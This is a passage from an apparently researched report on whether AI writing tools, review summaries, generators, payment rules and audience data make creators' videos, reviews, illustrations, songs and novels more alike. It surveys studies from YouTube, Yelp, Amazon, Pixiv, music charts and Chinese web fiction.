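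The trial also provides a rare figure for how often creators follow a tool's suggestions. The AI's exact title appeared on 11.7% of all videos in the trial, or about 23% of the videos by the half of creators who had the tool. Others will have edited the suggestion or taken an idea from it. In a survey, some users said the AI titles had inspired them to write better ones.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the AI-suggested title reduced watches by 38% for makers who would have written a title anyway. Videos did better when their makers changed the suggestion more, with watches 9.8% higher for every 10% drop in similarity between the suggested title and the final one. But the makers chose how much to rewrite, and those who put more work into the title may also have put more work into the video.

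If rewriting does help, creators have a reason to move away from the shared suggestion, and their titles should stay more varied than the tool's own output. The trial could have tested this, but its main outcomes were watches, watch time, and whether a video had a title and tags. The researchers also examined the vocabulary of individual titles. None of these measures compares one creator's titles with another's.

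Checking would be fairly simple, because each group uploaded more than five million videos. The platform could convert the titles to embeddings and compare the average similarity within each group. A difference would show the tool's effect on titles, but not on the videos, which were already finished when the tool processed them.

The gain for the platform as a whole may also be smaller than the trial suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that giving everyone the tool would produce billions of extra watches. But some of the extra viewing in the trial may have come at the expense of other people's videos, and that advantage would disappear if every video had a good title.

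*Adoption, Adjustment, and Achievement* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI writing assistant on a Chinese platform where people recommend products to shoppers. It compared creators who adopted the assistant with non-adopters, weighted to match the adopters' trend before adoption. Adopters published more posts of higher quality, but neither outcome measures whether the posts became more alike. Adopters also wrote different kinds of posts from non-adopters before they had the assistant, which makes it harder to attribute later differences to the tool.

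### A checklist on Yelp

Of these tools, a checklist on the review site Yelp is the closest to an adviser in the strict sense. In April 2023 Yelp began to show the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" above the box where people write restaurant reviews. When AI detects that the writer has covered a topic, the word turns green with a checkmark. The tool doesn't write any of the review, and people can post without covering all three topics.

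Wang, Liang and Wei (2025), in *AI in the Pen*, studied 1.56 million reviews in seven American cities. Yelp gave everyone the prompts at once, so no region could serve as a comparison. The researchers instead compared changes in reviews during 2023 with changes during 2022, and got consistent results from a comparison with Google reviews of the same restaurants. Reviews became 4.8% longer and covered the three topics more evenly. People wrote about 2.5% fewer reviews, and readers gave them 3.7% fewer helpful votes.

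Reviews that cover more topics can also be more alike. Suppose three people review the same restaurant, one writing only about the food, one only about the service and one only about the room. If the prompts lead each of them to give a third of the review to each topic, every review covers more, but all three now have the same mix of topics. The measure of topic balance is calculated for each review separately, so it would show the broader coverage but not the increased similarity.

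Inexperienced reviewers' reviews grew longer and shifted more toward service and ambiance than experienced reviewers' did. This fits the evidence from popularity signals that advice most influences people without firm ideas of their own. Experienced reviewers tried to follow the prompts while keeping their own style, and their reviews became more complicated and lost more helpful votes.

### Summaries that made reviews more varied

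A study of Amazon suggests the opposite. Amazon uses AI to condense existing customer reviews into a short summary on the product page. When announcing the feature, Amazon said it might offer the summaries on more products and to more customers in the following months, and a gradual launch lets researchers compare products with and without summaries. *Less to Process, More to Express* (2025), a University of Florida working paper by Yi Su and others, used the launch as a natural experiment and found that the summaries made new reviews significantly more diverse, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis (2026), *Selling Advice*.

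Su and colleagues argue that a summary saves people the effort of working out what earlier reviewers said, leaving them more energy to describe something new. In support of this, the effect was stronger for products with little description or widely differing ratings, where earlier reviews take the most effort to digest.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, found much the same on two Chinese travel platforms. After the platforms introduced summaries of review text, text-only reviews became more novel in meaning, and a larger share of reviews combined text and images. When the summaries also covered images, more people wrote text alone, and the images people posted became more novel. In both cases, reviewers seem to have moved toward what the summaries left out.

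But two other studies found imitation. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that after AI summaries appeared, reviews were fewer and shorter, and inexperienced users in particular copied the summary's style. Koo and others (2025), cited by Wang, Liang and Wei, reported that people wrote reviews more similar to such summaries after seeing them.

The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. A review can be worded more like the summary and still contain a detail that no earlier review had. The mix of reviewers could also matter. If newcomers copy the summary and regulars avoid it, the average effect will depend on how many of each a site has.

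The Amazon result does not show that an engagement adviser would add variety, because reviewers who see a summary and people who use such an adviser have different incentives. Readers can see when a reviewer has only repeated the summary, so reviewers are in roughly the same position as the writers whom Jo and Raghavan promised a bonus for originality. A video maker who repeats a hit may still win thousands of views from people who missed the original.

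It does suggest a different kind of adviser, one that shows creators what is missing instead of what has worked. YouTube's Inspiration tab, for example, could summarize what recent videos on a topic had covered and leave out their view counts. Nobody seems to have tested whether creators would respond as Amazon's reviewers did.

### Illustrators who faced AI competition

AI can also affect what creators make by competing with them rather than advising them. Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime and manga art, with more than 100 million registered users. On October 3, 2022, the company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. The following month, AI produced about 22% of the illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of the comics, because the generator struggled to keep a character's hair and clothing the same from one panel to the next.

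*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. It studied people who were active before the launch, fewer than 0.5% of whom took up AI as their main tool. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists' uploads. Bookmarks, which users add to save pictures they like, fell by about 30% per illustration.

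The researchers then compared illustrators by how heavily AI images had entered their usual subjects, using the tags people attach to pictures and the franchises the pictures drew on, such as Pokémon. The 15% whose tags were most exposed to AI shifted away from the tags AI images used most heavily. Those tags made up about 20% of their total before the launch, and the share fell by about two percentage points afterward. The 15% whose franchises were most exposed began to draw on more franchises each month. The researchers found neither change among the other 85%.

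This resembles what models of competing creators predict for crowded subjects. Illustrators on Pixiv could see the crowding, as AI images filled the pages where their work appeared and it received fewer bookmarks.

However, an illustrator who broadens out does not necessarily make the catalogue more diverse. If a Pokémon artist and a *Naruto* artist each start drawing the other's franchise too, their portfolios become more alike, as with the two illustrators who both turned to steampunk airships. The franchise count would reflect only that each artist had broadened out. Moving away from the tags AI favors is better evidence of a real difference, at least between human work and AI work.

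The effect on the whole catalogue is harder to judge, because people who joined after the launch made about 90% of the AI images. A typical AI illustrator among these newcomers uploaded 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Unlike Change.org, Pixiv gained many new contributors. Whether they added variety depends on how different their pictures were from one another, which Kim and colleagues did not set out to measure.

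The data end in March 2023, shortly before Pixiv restricted mass uploads of AI images (some other art sites banned AI images entirely). The illustrators' responses may have been early reactions to an expected surge in AI images, and could have faded or grown since.

### Two changes to YouTube's advertising rules

Two changes in YouTube's advertising rules show that money can affect what creators make without any AI tool. Both are relevant to AI advisers because creators who follow engagement advice are usually trying to earn more from the same advertising system.

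For years, YouTube allowed ad breaks in the middle of a video only if the video lasted at least ten minutes. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, the economist Anna Kerkhof found that when YouTubers became able to fit more ad breaks into their videos, their content grew less like that of other channels.

One plausible reason for the result is that viewers dislike ads. If ten channels offer nearly the same bread video, viewers can leave the one with four ad breaks for one with none. A channel whose videos have no close substitute can show more ads and keep its audience. That would give channels a reason to differ rather than all chase the largest audience, as a simple account of commercial pressure might predict. The ten-minute rule also gave every channel the same reason to make longer videos, so videos could become more alike in length even as their content became more varied.

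The second change came in January 2018, when YouTube began requiring 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time over the previous year before a channel could earn advertising money. Many small channels lost this income at once. Lena Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Johannes Loh found in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* that the quality and diversity of the affected channels' videos fell.

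These results are evidence against the idea that the pursuit of advertising money, by itself, narrows what people make. In the first case, variety rose when creators could earn more, and in the second, it fell when they lost income. An AI adviser could still weaken the effect. The YouTubers in Kerkhof's study had to find their own ways of standing out, and presumably found different ones. If they had all asked one tool, some of them would have received the same answer.

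Rule changes also make it harder to study YouTube's AI advice by comparing videos from before and after its launch. In 2026 YouTube is again making its Partner Program harder to join while it extends Ask Studio to more creators. If small channels' videos become less varied next year, either the new threshold or the advice could be responsible. Researchers could separate the two only if some channels got one change without the other.

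## Music: what decades of recordings show

The studies of platform tools and rules cover a few years at most. Recorded music offers half a century of data, and because its makers have followed sales charts throughout, it can help show what happens when creators know what sold. Researchers disagree about whether popular songs have become more alike, largely because they study different songs and use different measures. Where songs did become more alike, there is little evidence that audience data was the cause.

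### Why two large studies disagree

In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 using the Million Song Dataset, a public collection of measurements of recorded songs. They noted which notes were sounding (pitch) and the color of the sound (timbre) on every beat, then counted how often each pattern occurred in samples of a million beats.

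Musicians kept using the same combinations of notes, and the ranking from most to least common was nearly identical in any two years. But over time they moved from one combination to the next in fewer ways. Timbre also narrowed from 1965 onward, as the most common sounds made up a growing share of the total. Serrà and colleagues suggest that listeners may not notice the narrowing because the most common sounds keep changing. A song from 2005 sounds different from one from 1985, which may make it harder to notice how similar it is to others from 2005.

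Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion in *The Evolution of Popular Music*. They analyzed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs that appeared between 1960 and 2010 in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly ranking of the most popular songs in the United States. They described each song as a mixture of 16 "topics", such as a type of chord change or "drums, aggressive, percussive". They measured diversity partly by how widely each year's songs spread around their average.

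That spread was smallest around 1984, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated the chart. It then grew, largely because of rap, and peaked in the early 2000s. A researcher would have found songs growing more alike in data ending in 1984 and less alike in data starting that year. Mauch and colleagues found no steady increase in similarity over the whole period.

One reason for the disagreement is that the studies cover different songs. When *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (2019) matched the Million Song Dataset with the Hot 100, only 6,661 of 905,896 songs had charted. Hits are also not representative of all songs. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) covers more than 500,000 songs released in Britain between 1985 and 2015. Songs became less happy over those years, but the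 ones that reached the charts were happier and more danceable than the rest.

Flexer (2026) surveys this research in *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* and notes that charts contain only commercially successful music, mostly from the United States. Collections such as the Million Song Dataset contain whatever music researchers could get. That dataset also includes only certain measurements of each song, and Flexer points out that the ones researchers used leave out rhythm.

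The studies also measure different things. Serrà and colleagues pooled the sounds of all songs, which doesn't show how the songs differ from one another. For example, if every song in one year is half guitar and half piano, and later 70% of songs use only guitar and 30% use only piano, the pool has narrowed from an even split to 70–30. But two songs picked at random, which used to have the same mix, now use different instruments 42% of the time. Mauch and colleagues measured the spread among songs, which is closer to collective diversity.

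Even studies of timbre can disagree. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) found no narrowing in how noisy sounds are or in how far their overtones depart from a regular pattern. It recommends that such studies draw conclusions only about the features they measure, not about "the music" as a whole.

### Similar songs in a more varied chart

The Pudding's *The Musical Diversity of Pop Songs* (2018) calculated the average distance between Hot 100 songs on eight features, such as energy and mood. The hits of 2012 to 2016 were more alike than those of any earlier period. The newsletter Stat Significant's *When Did Popular Music Become Standardized?* also describes hits becoming less varied. The two analyses aren't fully independent, because Stat Significant uses Spotify's song attributes and The Pudding's features come from the Echo Nest, whose data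 became part of Spotify's systems.

Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf supplied The Pudding with a score that compares top-ten songs only with others in their genre. By that score, songs became more varied from the late 1950s to the late 1980s and more alike from the 1990s on. Mauch and colleagues found growing variety in the 1990s, but both results can be true. Suppose a chart has ten rock songs with an average distance of 6. Later it has five rock songs and five rap songs. Songs within each genre are now only 4 apart, but a rock song and a rap song are 10 apart. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a genre and 25 are mixed, so the average distance is

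(20 × 4 + 25 × 10) / 45 = 7.3.

Each genre has narrowed by a third, while the chart as a whole has become more varied. An adviser could have the same effect on YouTube, making bread videos more alike while new kinds of channel hid the change in the overall average. But The Pudding's measure shows narrowing across the whole chart, so the result must also depend on which features are measured.

The Pudding suggests that the narrowing happened because a few producers came to make more of the hits, an explanation that doesn't depend on audience data. In the late 1980s, the ten most successful producers were responsible for about 19% of the songs that reached the top five. From 2010 to 2014, the top ten's share was about 40%. The journalist John Seabrook told The Pudding that teams of specialists now assemble songs from separately made beats and hooks. A few producers supplying many singers are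 a little like an AI adviser with many users.

But the producers' own songs can explain only part of the convergence. If the ten shared their 40% equally, the chance that two hits came from the same one of them would be

10 × 0.04² = 1.6%.

Unequal shares and joint credits would raise that figure, but most pairs of hits would still have no top producer in common. The top producers could have made the whole chart more alike only if others adopted their methods.

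### Into the streaming era

Newer studies cover more recent music but don't resolve the disagreement. Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music*, analyzed digital transcriptions of about 20,000 pieces, the latest from 2021. They represented each piece as a network of notes and measured how varied the transitions between notes were. Classical music and jazz became simpler over the decades, while pop, rock, hip-hop and electronic music stayed roughly level. These results show no sign that streaming simplified pop, but transcriptions can't capture timbre or production, where much of the change may be.

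Flexer describes two other studies that did find simplification. Hamilton and Pearce (2024) found that the melodies of top-five American songs became less complex between 1950 and 2023. Parada-Cabaleiro and others (2024) found that vocabulary and structure became simpler across more than 350,000 English lyrics from 1970 to 2020. But simple songs aren't necessarily similar, since "Three Blind Mice" and "Frère Jacques" are both very simple and easy to tell apart.

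In *MGPHot*, Oramas, Gouyon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 58 attributes that trained musicologists had assigned to more than 21,000 Hot 100 songs from 1958 to 2022. They found major style changes in 1964, 1983 and 2016, and smaller ones in 1991 and 2007. The 2016 change fits the rise of streaming, but a style change can make songs either more or less alike.

Streaming has also changed what the charts measure. Britain's official chart started counting audio streams in 2014. In *Is it getting harder to make a hit?*, Lech, Lehmann and Juul (2024) found that the workings of the US Hot 100 had changed markedly, especially in the past 15 years, and that hits now last longer. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) follows the Hot 100 up to January 2026, but studies the songs' ranks, not their sound. Most of the studies of sound end by 2023, too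 early to show how AI advisers have affected music.

### When everyone can see the results

The Eurovision Song Contest is a small test of whether artists copy what has succeeded, because each country enters one song and the votes are public. *Breaking the Code* (Amaral, Capozzi and Helbing, 2025) covers the entries from 1956 to 2024. By the early 1990s, nearly 80% of winning songs were in English. The share of entries in English jumped in 1999, and since then more than 70% of songs have been wholly or partly in English.

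Amaral and colleagues interpret the jump in English-language songs as countries learning what wins, but the contest's rules better explain its timing. Countries had to sing in a national language from 1977 until Eurovision dropped the requirement in 1999. English also rose temporarily from 1973 to 1976, when countries could choose their language. The advantage of English may well explain why countries switched, but the rule had preserved a variety of languages for two decades.

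Other evidence fits copying better. After accounting for differences between countries, Amaral and colleagues found that the share of English among the top five songs of the previous three years predicted the language of entries from 10 of 18 countries. France, Italy, Portugal and Spain kept mostly to their own languages, probably because they valued singing in those languages more than a better chance of winning.

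The pattern for danceability is harder to interpret. Entries from 11 of 20 countries followed the average of all the other entries from the previous three years, not just the successful ones. That could be imitation, or every country could have been following the same fashion in pop music. Entries also moved toward pop, but only about half of the winners since 1970 have been pop songs, so countries had less reason to converge on a genre than on a language.

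### Electronic sales counts in 1991

Until 1991, Billboard relied on record stores to report what was selling, which left room for guesswork and bribery. Starting with the album chart dated May 25, 1991, it replaced those reports with figures from SoundScan, which counted sales from bar codes scanned at the checkout. According to Radio X (2021), the new figures showed that country, hip-hop, alternative rock and heavy metal were far more popular than the industry had believed. The pop trio the Triplets had a top-20 single at the time, but their album dropped off the chart.

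Mauch and colleagues found that the chart's variety kept rising after this change, until the early 2000s. Better audience data therefore does not always make creators converge. Data can correct a mistaken belief about what people like, and the belief corrected in 1991 had favored mainstream pop.

But the change in style came too early for SoundScan to have started it. Mauch and colleagues date the fastest change to the first quarter of 1991, before the new album chart appeared, and the Hot 100 didn't switch to electronic data until that November. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that SoundScan had offered its data to record labels in October 1990, but songs that charted a few months later would mostly have been in production already. Rap was also rising before then.

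The new counts may have changed what the charts showed more than they changed the music itself. The Ringer (2021) says SoundScan helped reveal genre revolutions that had already happened. If so, some of the variety that Mauch and colleagues found after 1991 was already in record stores before it reached the chart. However, The Society Pages reports that stores with Black customers had less influence on the sales figures after the change.

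The counts did matter to the people who chose which records to make. *When Market Information Constitutes Fields* uses the Billboard chart to argue that changing how an industry gets its market information can abruptly change how it understands that market. It is harder to establish how labels responded. The number of different songs on the Hot 100 fell during the 1990s, as one might expect if labels put more money behind proven acts. But Interiano and colleagues cite a study by Ordanini and Nunes that traces this fall back to 1974, long before SoundScan, and finds that it reversed around 2003.

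Albums moved in the opposite direction. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* found that the average album spent about 13 weeks of the year on the American chart in 1990 but only about 5 in 2014–15. Germany's chart followed almost the same path, although SoundScan counted sales in American stores. Unless Germany changed its counting at about the same time, something other than SoundScan probably sped up both charts.

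### Paid after 30 seconds

Spotify counts a play once someone has listened for 30 seconds, and the play counts the same whether the song lasts two minutes or six. It pays out a share of its revenue in proportion to plays, so musicians have a reason to make short songs that hold listeners through the opening.

Suppose two musicians split a pool of money in proportion to their plays, and each has fans who listen to them for an hour. With four-minute songs, each gets 15 plays and half of the money. If one switches to songs of two and a half minutes, that musician gets 24 plays to the other's 15, and 62% of the money. If both switch, each gets 24 plays and half of the money again, so neither earns more from making shorter songs. Unlike a sales chart, this payment rule favors shorter songs whatever the audience prefers.

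This is a prediction from incentives, and the evidence that musicians responded to them is weaker. In a student project, *Designed Not to Be Skipped*, Chen, Wong and Zhao compare the length and five other features of 24,206 Hot 100 songs from before 2010, from 2010 to 2019, and since 2020. They describe the patterns as consistent with an economy in which listeners can easily skip. But a comparison of three periods can't separate the effect of payment per play from other changes, such as in rap's popularity or the way Billboard ranks songs.

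Hubert Léveillé Gauvin (2018) found that the average introduction of an American top-ten single shrank from more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s to about 5 seconds in 2015. The decline was well under way when Spotify reached the United States in 2011, so the 30-second payment rule can't have started it. Musicians already had reasons to start quickly, because radio listeners could change stations and CD players had skip buttons.

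Streaming reached different countries in different years, so a better test would compare songs by local artists in countries with and without it, as Corpus and colleagues did with petitions in Australia. The comparison would have to exclude artists who sell mainly abroad, because they would respond to foreign payment rules.

### Songs for short videos

Musicians can also find listeners through short-video apps such as TikTok, where users add part of a song to their own clips and viewers who like it may look up the full recording. TikTok spread worldwide only in 2018, so it cannot explain the strong similarity among the hits of 2012 to 2016 or the change of style that Oramas and colleagues date to 2016.

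TikTok's later influence is hard to separate from that of streaming pay, because both encourage musicians to grab attention quickly. But a play on Spotify counts only after 30 seconds of listening, whereas a TikTok clip can use any part of a song. Streaming pay should therefore shorten introductions, while short video should reward a catchy passage that works on its own, wherever it comes in the song. If songs made for TikTok have ordinary openings and a self-contained 15 seconds in the middle, promotion on TikTok is more likely to be the cause than streaming pay.

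Short videos could also make songs either more or less alike. Musicians who copy the passage used in last month's dance craze make songs more similar, but a user looking for a sound to suit a particular joke may want something no other song offers.

### Slightly different from the competition

*What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* (Askin and Mauskapf, 2017) examined which Hot 100 songs from 1958 to 2013 climbed highest. It found that hits tend to resemble other popular songs of the moment but differ from them in some ways, a pattern it calls optimal differentiation. According to Interiano and colleagues' summary, songs too similar to their neighbors had more trouble climbing the chart, while an especially unusual song could benefit from having little competition.

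The study has two limits as a guide for songwriters. It shows a correlation, so something else about these songs, such as a better singer, could have helped them. It also includes only songs that reached the Hot 100, so it can't show how much difference would keep a song off the chart.

Mauch and colleagues compared songs by the Beatles and the Rolling Stones with the rest of the chart on four broad measures of sound. The bands' songs were well ahead of a trend the chart was already following on two of the measures, and much like everyone else's on the other two. The trend had begun before the Beatles' first big American hit, so the bands didn't start it, but exaggerating it may have helped them succeed.

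An adviser that had learned about optimal differentiation would recommend that a songwriter depart slightly from the average of recent hits in their genre, rather than copy the current number one. Whether this makes songs more varied depends on who else gets the advice.

Suppose the hits in a genre average 120 beats per minute and the ideal difference from that average is 8. If the adviser tells every songwriter to speed up, all the new songs run at 128 and none stands out. The next year, the adviser will start from 128. Songs would keep changing from year to year but stay alike within each year. Serrà and colleagues found a similar pattern for timbre, though long before AI advisers existed.

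If the adviser instead tells half of the songwriters to speed up and half to slow down, and they all follow the advice exactly, the average tempo stays at 120 but every song is 8 away from it. The genre then has only two tempos, 112 and 128.

The adviser could do better by varying the feature as well as the direction. If one song is 8 units faster than average and another is 8 units louder, on comparable scales, the distance between them is

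√(8² + 8²) = 11.3.

They differ more from each other than either does from the average. To produce that result, the adviser would have to keep track of what it had told other songwriters. If it worked out the best single step for each songwriter separately, it could easily send them all in the same direction.

### Can software predict a hit?

An adviser's influence on music also depends on how well anyone can forecast success. Raustiala and Sprigman (2019) expect streaming data to make this much easier. In *The Second Digital Disruption*, they argue that companies such as Netflix, Amazon and Spotify can lower the risk of failure by using what they know about audiences to decide what to buy or make.

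The evidence from songs is more modest. Interiano and colleagues trained software on the sound of earlier songs to predict which songs would reach the British top 100 in 2014. Its predictions were right about 74% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of charting and non-charting songs, where guessing would be right half the time. Adding information about whether the artist had charted in the previous five years raised accuracy to 85%. That extra information is no use for advice, since newcomers can't change their chart history.

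The 74% figure is also less impressive in practice than it sounds, because very few songs chart. Interiano and colleagues' data for 2014 included 526 songs that charted and 13,592 that did not. If the software were right 74% of the time for each group, it would sort them as follows.

| | Predicted to chart | Predicted not to chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charted | 389 | 137 | 526 |
| Did not chart | 3,534 | 10,058 | 13,592 |
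| Total | 3,923 | 10,195 | 14,118 |

About 10% of the songs the software favored would have charted, compared with 3.7% of songs in general. A label choosing among thousands of recordings could find that improvement valuable, but a songwriter with one favored song would still have about a 90% chance of missing the charts.

The software was most accurate when trained on recent music. It was right 74% of the time when trained only on songs from 2013, and about 70% of the time when trained on songs from every year since 1985. Advice from such a system would therefore lean toward the previous year's music, and everyone who used the same charts would get similar advice.

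Musicians can also consult dashboards, such as Spotify for Artists, that show how their own songs are doing. There seems to be little evidence that these dashboards change what musicians record. Since each artist sees mainly their own figures, artists are more likely to repeat themselves, as the Reddit writers who won awards did, than to become more like each other.

### Cheap recording and a larger catalogue

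Hits may have become more alike by some measures, but Waldfogel (2022) reports in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* that the number of new songs released each year more than tripled as recording and distribution became cheap. Spotify added nearly a million songs in 2017. Musicians used to need a record label's money to reach a large audience, but now they can record on a laptop and publish online.

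Waldfogel argues that these extra songs are valuable because nobody can reliably predict hits, as the Music Lab experiment also suggests. If labels could predict sales perfectly, the songs they turned down would all be less popular than the ones they released. Because labels often guess wrong, some of the songs they would have rejected turn out to be hits.

Releasing more songs adds more sales when labels can't predict hits. Suppose 10 of 300 songs would sell 100 copies each and the rest 1 copy each, for total sales of 1,290, and a label has money to release only 100. If it predicts perfectly, it releases all 10 hits and sells 1,090 copies, so releasing the other 200 songs adds only 200 sales. If it chooses at random, it sells 430 copies on average, and releasing the rest adds 860. For real music, Waldfogel cites an estimate by Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) that listeners gained about 20 times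 as much from newly created songs as they would have from a wider choice of existing songs in online stores.

These are gains in sales and listeners' enjoyment, not in how much the songs differ from one another. A million recordings made with the same drum loops could be very similar. Even so, many of the extra songs come from people labels would have turned away, and some succeed. Waldfogel reports that music from independent labels makes up a growing share of successful releases.

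An AI adviser could undo part of this gain without preventing anyone from publishing. Labels used to decide which songs were worth recording. Musicians now decide for themselves, but if they all consult the same forecast before starting, the forecast takes over the labels' old role. Unlike a single forecast, rival labels could disagree about a song, so a musician rejected by one could try another. In the 2014 example, musicians who dropped every song the software rejected would have abandoned 137 of the 526 that went on to chart.

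## Case studies and fieldwork: publishers, newsrooms, studios and YouTubers

Recordings show what musicians released, but not how they decided to make it. To learn how creators make such decisions, researchers have observed or interviewed people in newsrooms, on Chinese fiction sites and at an adult film company, as well as YouTubers. These studies mostly address the first step in the argument, whether creators act on audience data. Creators often do, especially when whoever holds the data also decides what gets seen or paid for. Very few of the studies measured whether the work became more alike.

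### Books chosen by their early readers

Book publishers, like record labels, have to guess what will sell. Maurer (2018), in *Digital Publishing*, argues that the only service that could justify publishers' share of the money is finding the worthwhile titles among the million or so books people write each year. For most of the twentieth century, publishers could do this only by human judgment, but they can now also use data about readers.

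Wattpad and Inkitt host stories by amateur writers and record how people read them. Wattpad's Story DNA software combines this record with an analysis of features of the text, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, to help editors choose stories for print and film. Inkitt looks for stories that readers keep coming back to, edits the best-performing ones and sells them in a second app, Galatea.

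Other software uses only the text, without data from readers. For *The Bestseller Code* (2016), the former editor Jodie Archer and the literary scholar Matthew Jockers trained a model on the text of nearly 5,000 novels, about 500 of them New York Times bestsellers. It distinguished bestsellers from other novels about 80% of the time. As with the hit-song software, most of the manuscripts such a model picked would still not become bestsellers, because so few novels do.

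A very unusual story can do well on Inkitt if the people who find it read to the end. By contrast, a model of past bestsellers can score a manuscript that nobody has read, but only by how much it resembles books that have already sold.

Archer and Jockers also describe patterns that a writer could follow. Bestselling novelists tend to spend about a third of a book on one or two subjects, and scenes of human closeness are especially common in their work. John Grisham concentrates on the law, for example, and Danielle Steel on home life. If a thousand novelists each concentrated on a main subject in this way, their books would have similar proportions but could still be about different things. If they all wrote more scenes of closeness, their subjects would become more alike too.

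Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this has changed the range of books. Wattpad could find out by having its editors choose stories from the same pool with and without the software, and comparing how varied the two selections are.

### Paying authors by the page

The way Amazon pays self-published authors affects what they write. Subscribers to its Kindle Unlimited service can read as many of the included books as they like. Until mid-2015, Amazon paid authors the same amount for every borrowed book once the reader had finished 10% of it. Since then it has paid for each page a subscriber reads.

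Suppose the old payment was a flat $1.30 per book and the new one is half a cent per page read. A 40-page story and a 400-page novel used to earn $1.30 each. Now the story earns $0.20 and the novel $2.00, if readers finish them. The old rule rewarded authors who cut a novel into short installments, and the new one rewards long books that hold readers to the end. Some authors padded their books with extra stories, and Amazon capped payment at 3,000 pages per book.

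Like Spotify's payment per play, this rule gives everyone the same incentive about length, though it involves no prediction or advice. There seems to be no study of how the change affected the variety of books.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 14,419 self-published genre novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They used software to estimate how much of each book AI had written. Novels that were more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but 12% of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

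In the study's sample, the cumulative number of released books grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. But the sample has no books from before 2023, so the cumulative number would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters studied even if authors had published at a constant rate. Revenue from each book's first 90 days on sale, including preorders, is a fairer comparison. Among books that sold at all, average revenue over that period was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres.

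Books without AI text outsold those with it by a smaller margin in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this is because books in those genres compete to be borrowed by the same pool of subscribers. But the comparison is between genres, and romance readers may differ from science fiction readers in other ways.

The researchers also looked for rare expressions, defined as those found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among top-selling books, those with substantial AI text used more of these expressions, and the highest earners used the most. This shows that successful AI novels reuse language from earlier books. The novels may still be no more alike, since each could borrow from different books, and the researchers did not compare them with one another.

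### Web novelists in China

China has the largest market in which novelists write directly for a platform's audience. By the end of 2025 it had more than 33 million online works and over half a billion readers, according to Xinhua's *China's online literature grows in scale, expands global reach* (2026). Many novels run to millions of characters, and authors publish new chapters daily while readers comment, subscribe or leave.

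Readers on Qidian, one of the leading sites, have paid for chapters since 2003. For *Algorithmic Drive, Aesthetic Transformation and the Production Logic of Chinese Online Literature*, Wang and Wang (2025) interviewed ten authors, surveyed 70 authors and 40 readers, and opened writer and reader accounts on the site. They describe how, after paid reading began, new writers copied the narrative framework of *Fengzi Wuyu*, a long fantasy that had begun as a free serial in Taiwan, and added more *shuangdian*, moments that readers find emotionally satisfying. This copying began long before AI writing tools existed.

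Wang and Wang nevertheless conclude that algorithms change how creativity works on Qidian without suppressing it, because payment draws in new writers and readers help shape the stories. Their interviews and examples support the idea that authors adapt to readers, but Wang and Wang did not measure whether novels as a group became more or less varied. They also found that writing more did not guarantee a good income. Of 50 authors, 24 averaged more than 10,000 characters a day, but only 11 earned more than 10,000 yuan a month.

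AI has made it much easier to write at that speed. For *规模大到失控，唐家三少急了* (2026), the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) interviewed a historical novelist, identified by the pseudonym Zhou Yiming. Zhou used to spend more than two hours a day writing two chapters of about 2,000 characters each. With AI, Zhou could turn an outline of about 1,000 characters into a 4,000-character chapter within minutes.

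Zhou gave up the method after more than half a year, partly because correcting the AI's text took almost as long as writing. The number of people following each day's chapter had also fallen from 500 or 600 to 80 or 90. Zhou blamed flat, wordy prose. Long serials may lose readers anyway, so one author's account can't establish the cause. But it shows that a writer can give up AI partly because of audience data when readers are paying and have many other novels to choose from.

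Another writer Zhou knows uses the same kind of data to produce more. This person runs dozens of accounts, writes a few hundred characters about a new premise, and has AI draft an outline and then the chapters. The writer continues the novels that make money, but drops any that has earned nothing after 100,000 characters or more and starts another. In the best months this has brought in 70,000 to 80,000 yuan or more.

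Here the writer tests whole novels the way a platform tests thumbnails. This could increase or reduce variety. Starting dozens of novels lets the writer try odd premises that nobody would spend a year on. But only the premises that earn quickly survive, so a novel that needs 300,000 characters to find its readers will never get that far.

Platforms and established authors mostly say that work is becoming more alike. In February 2026 the free reading site Tomato Novel said that some accounts were using AI to mass-produce crude, homogeneous fiction, and that one had updated more than a hundred works in a day. *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality* (Ji, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 writers joined a public letter in June against plagiarism, including the use of AI to rewrite existing novels. The novelist Zhang Wei, who writes as Tang Jia San Shao, says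 that people use AI to take the structure of a hit and fill it with new content.

These critics have a stake in this, since cheap novels compete with theirs, but there is some independent evidence that AI stories are repetitive. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) adapted the folklorist Vladimir Propp's method of breaking folk tales into standard plot functions, such as a hero's departure, and found that Chinese web fiction written by AI repeats the same structures.

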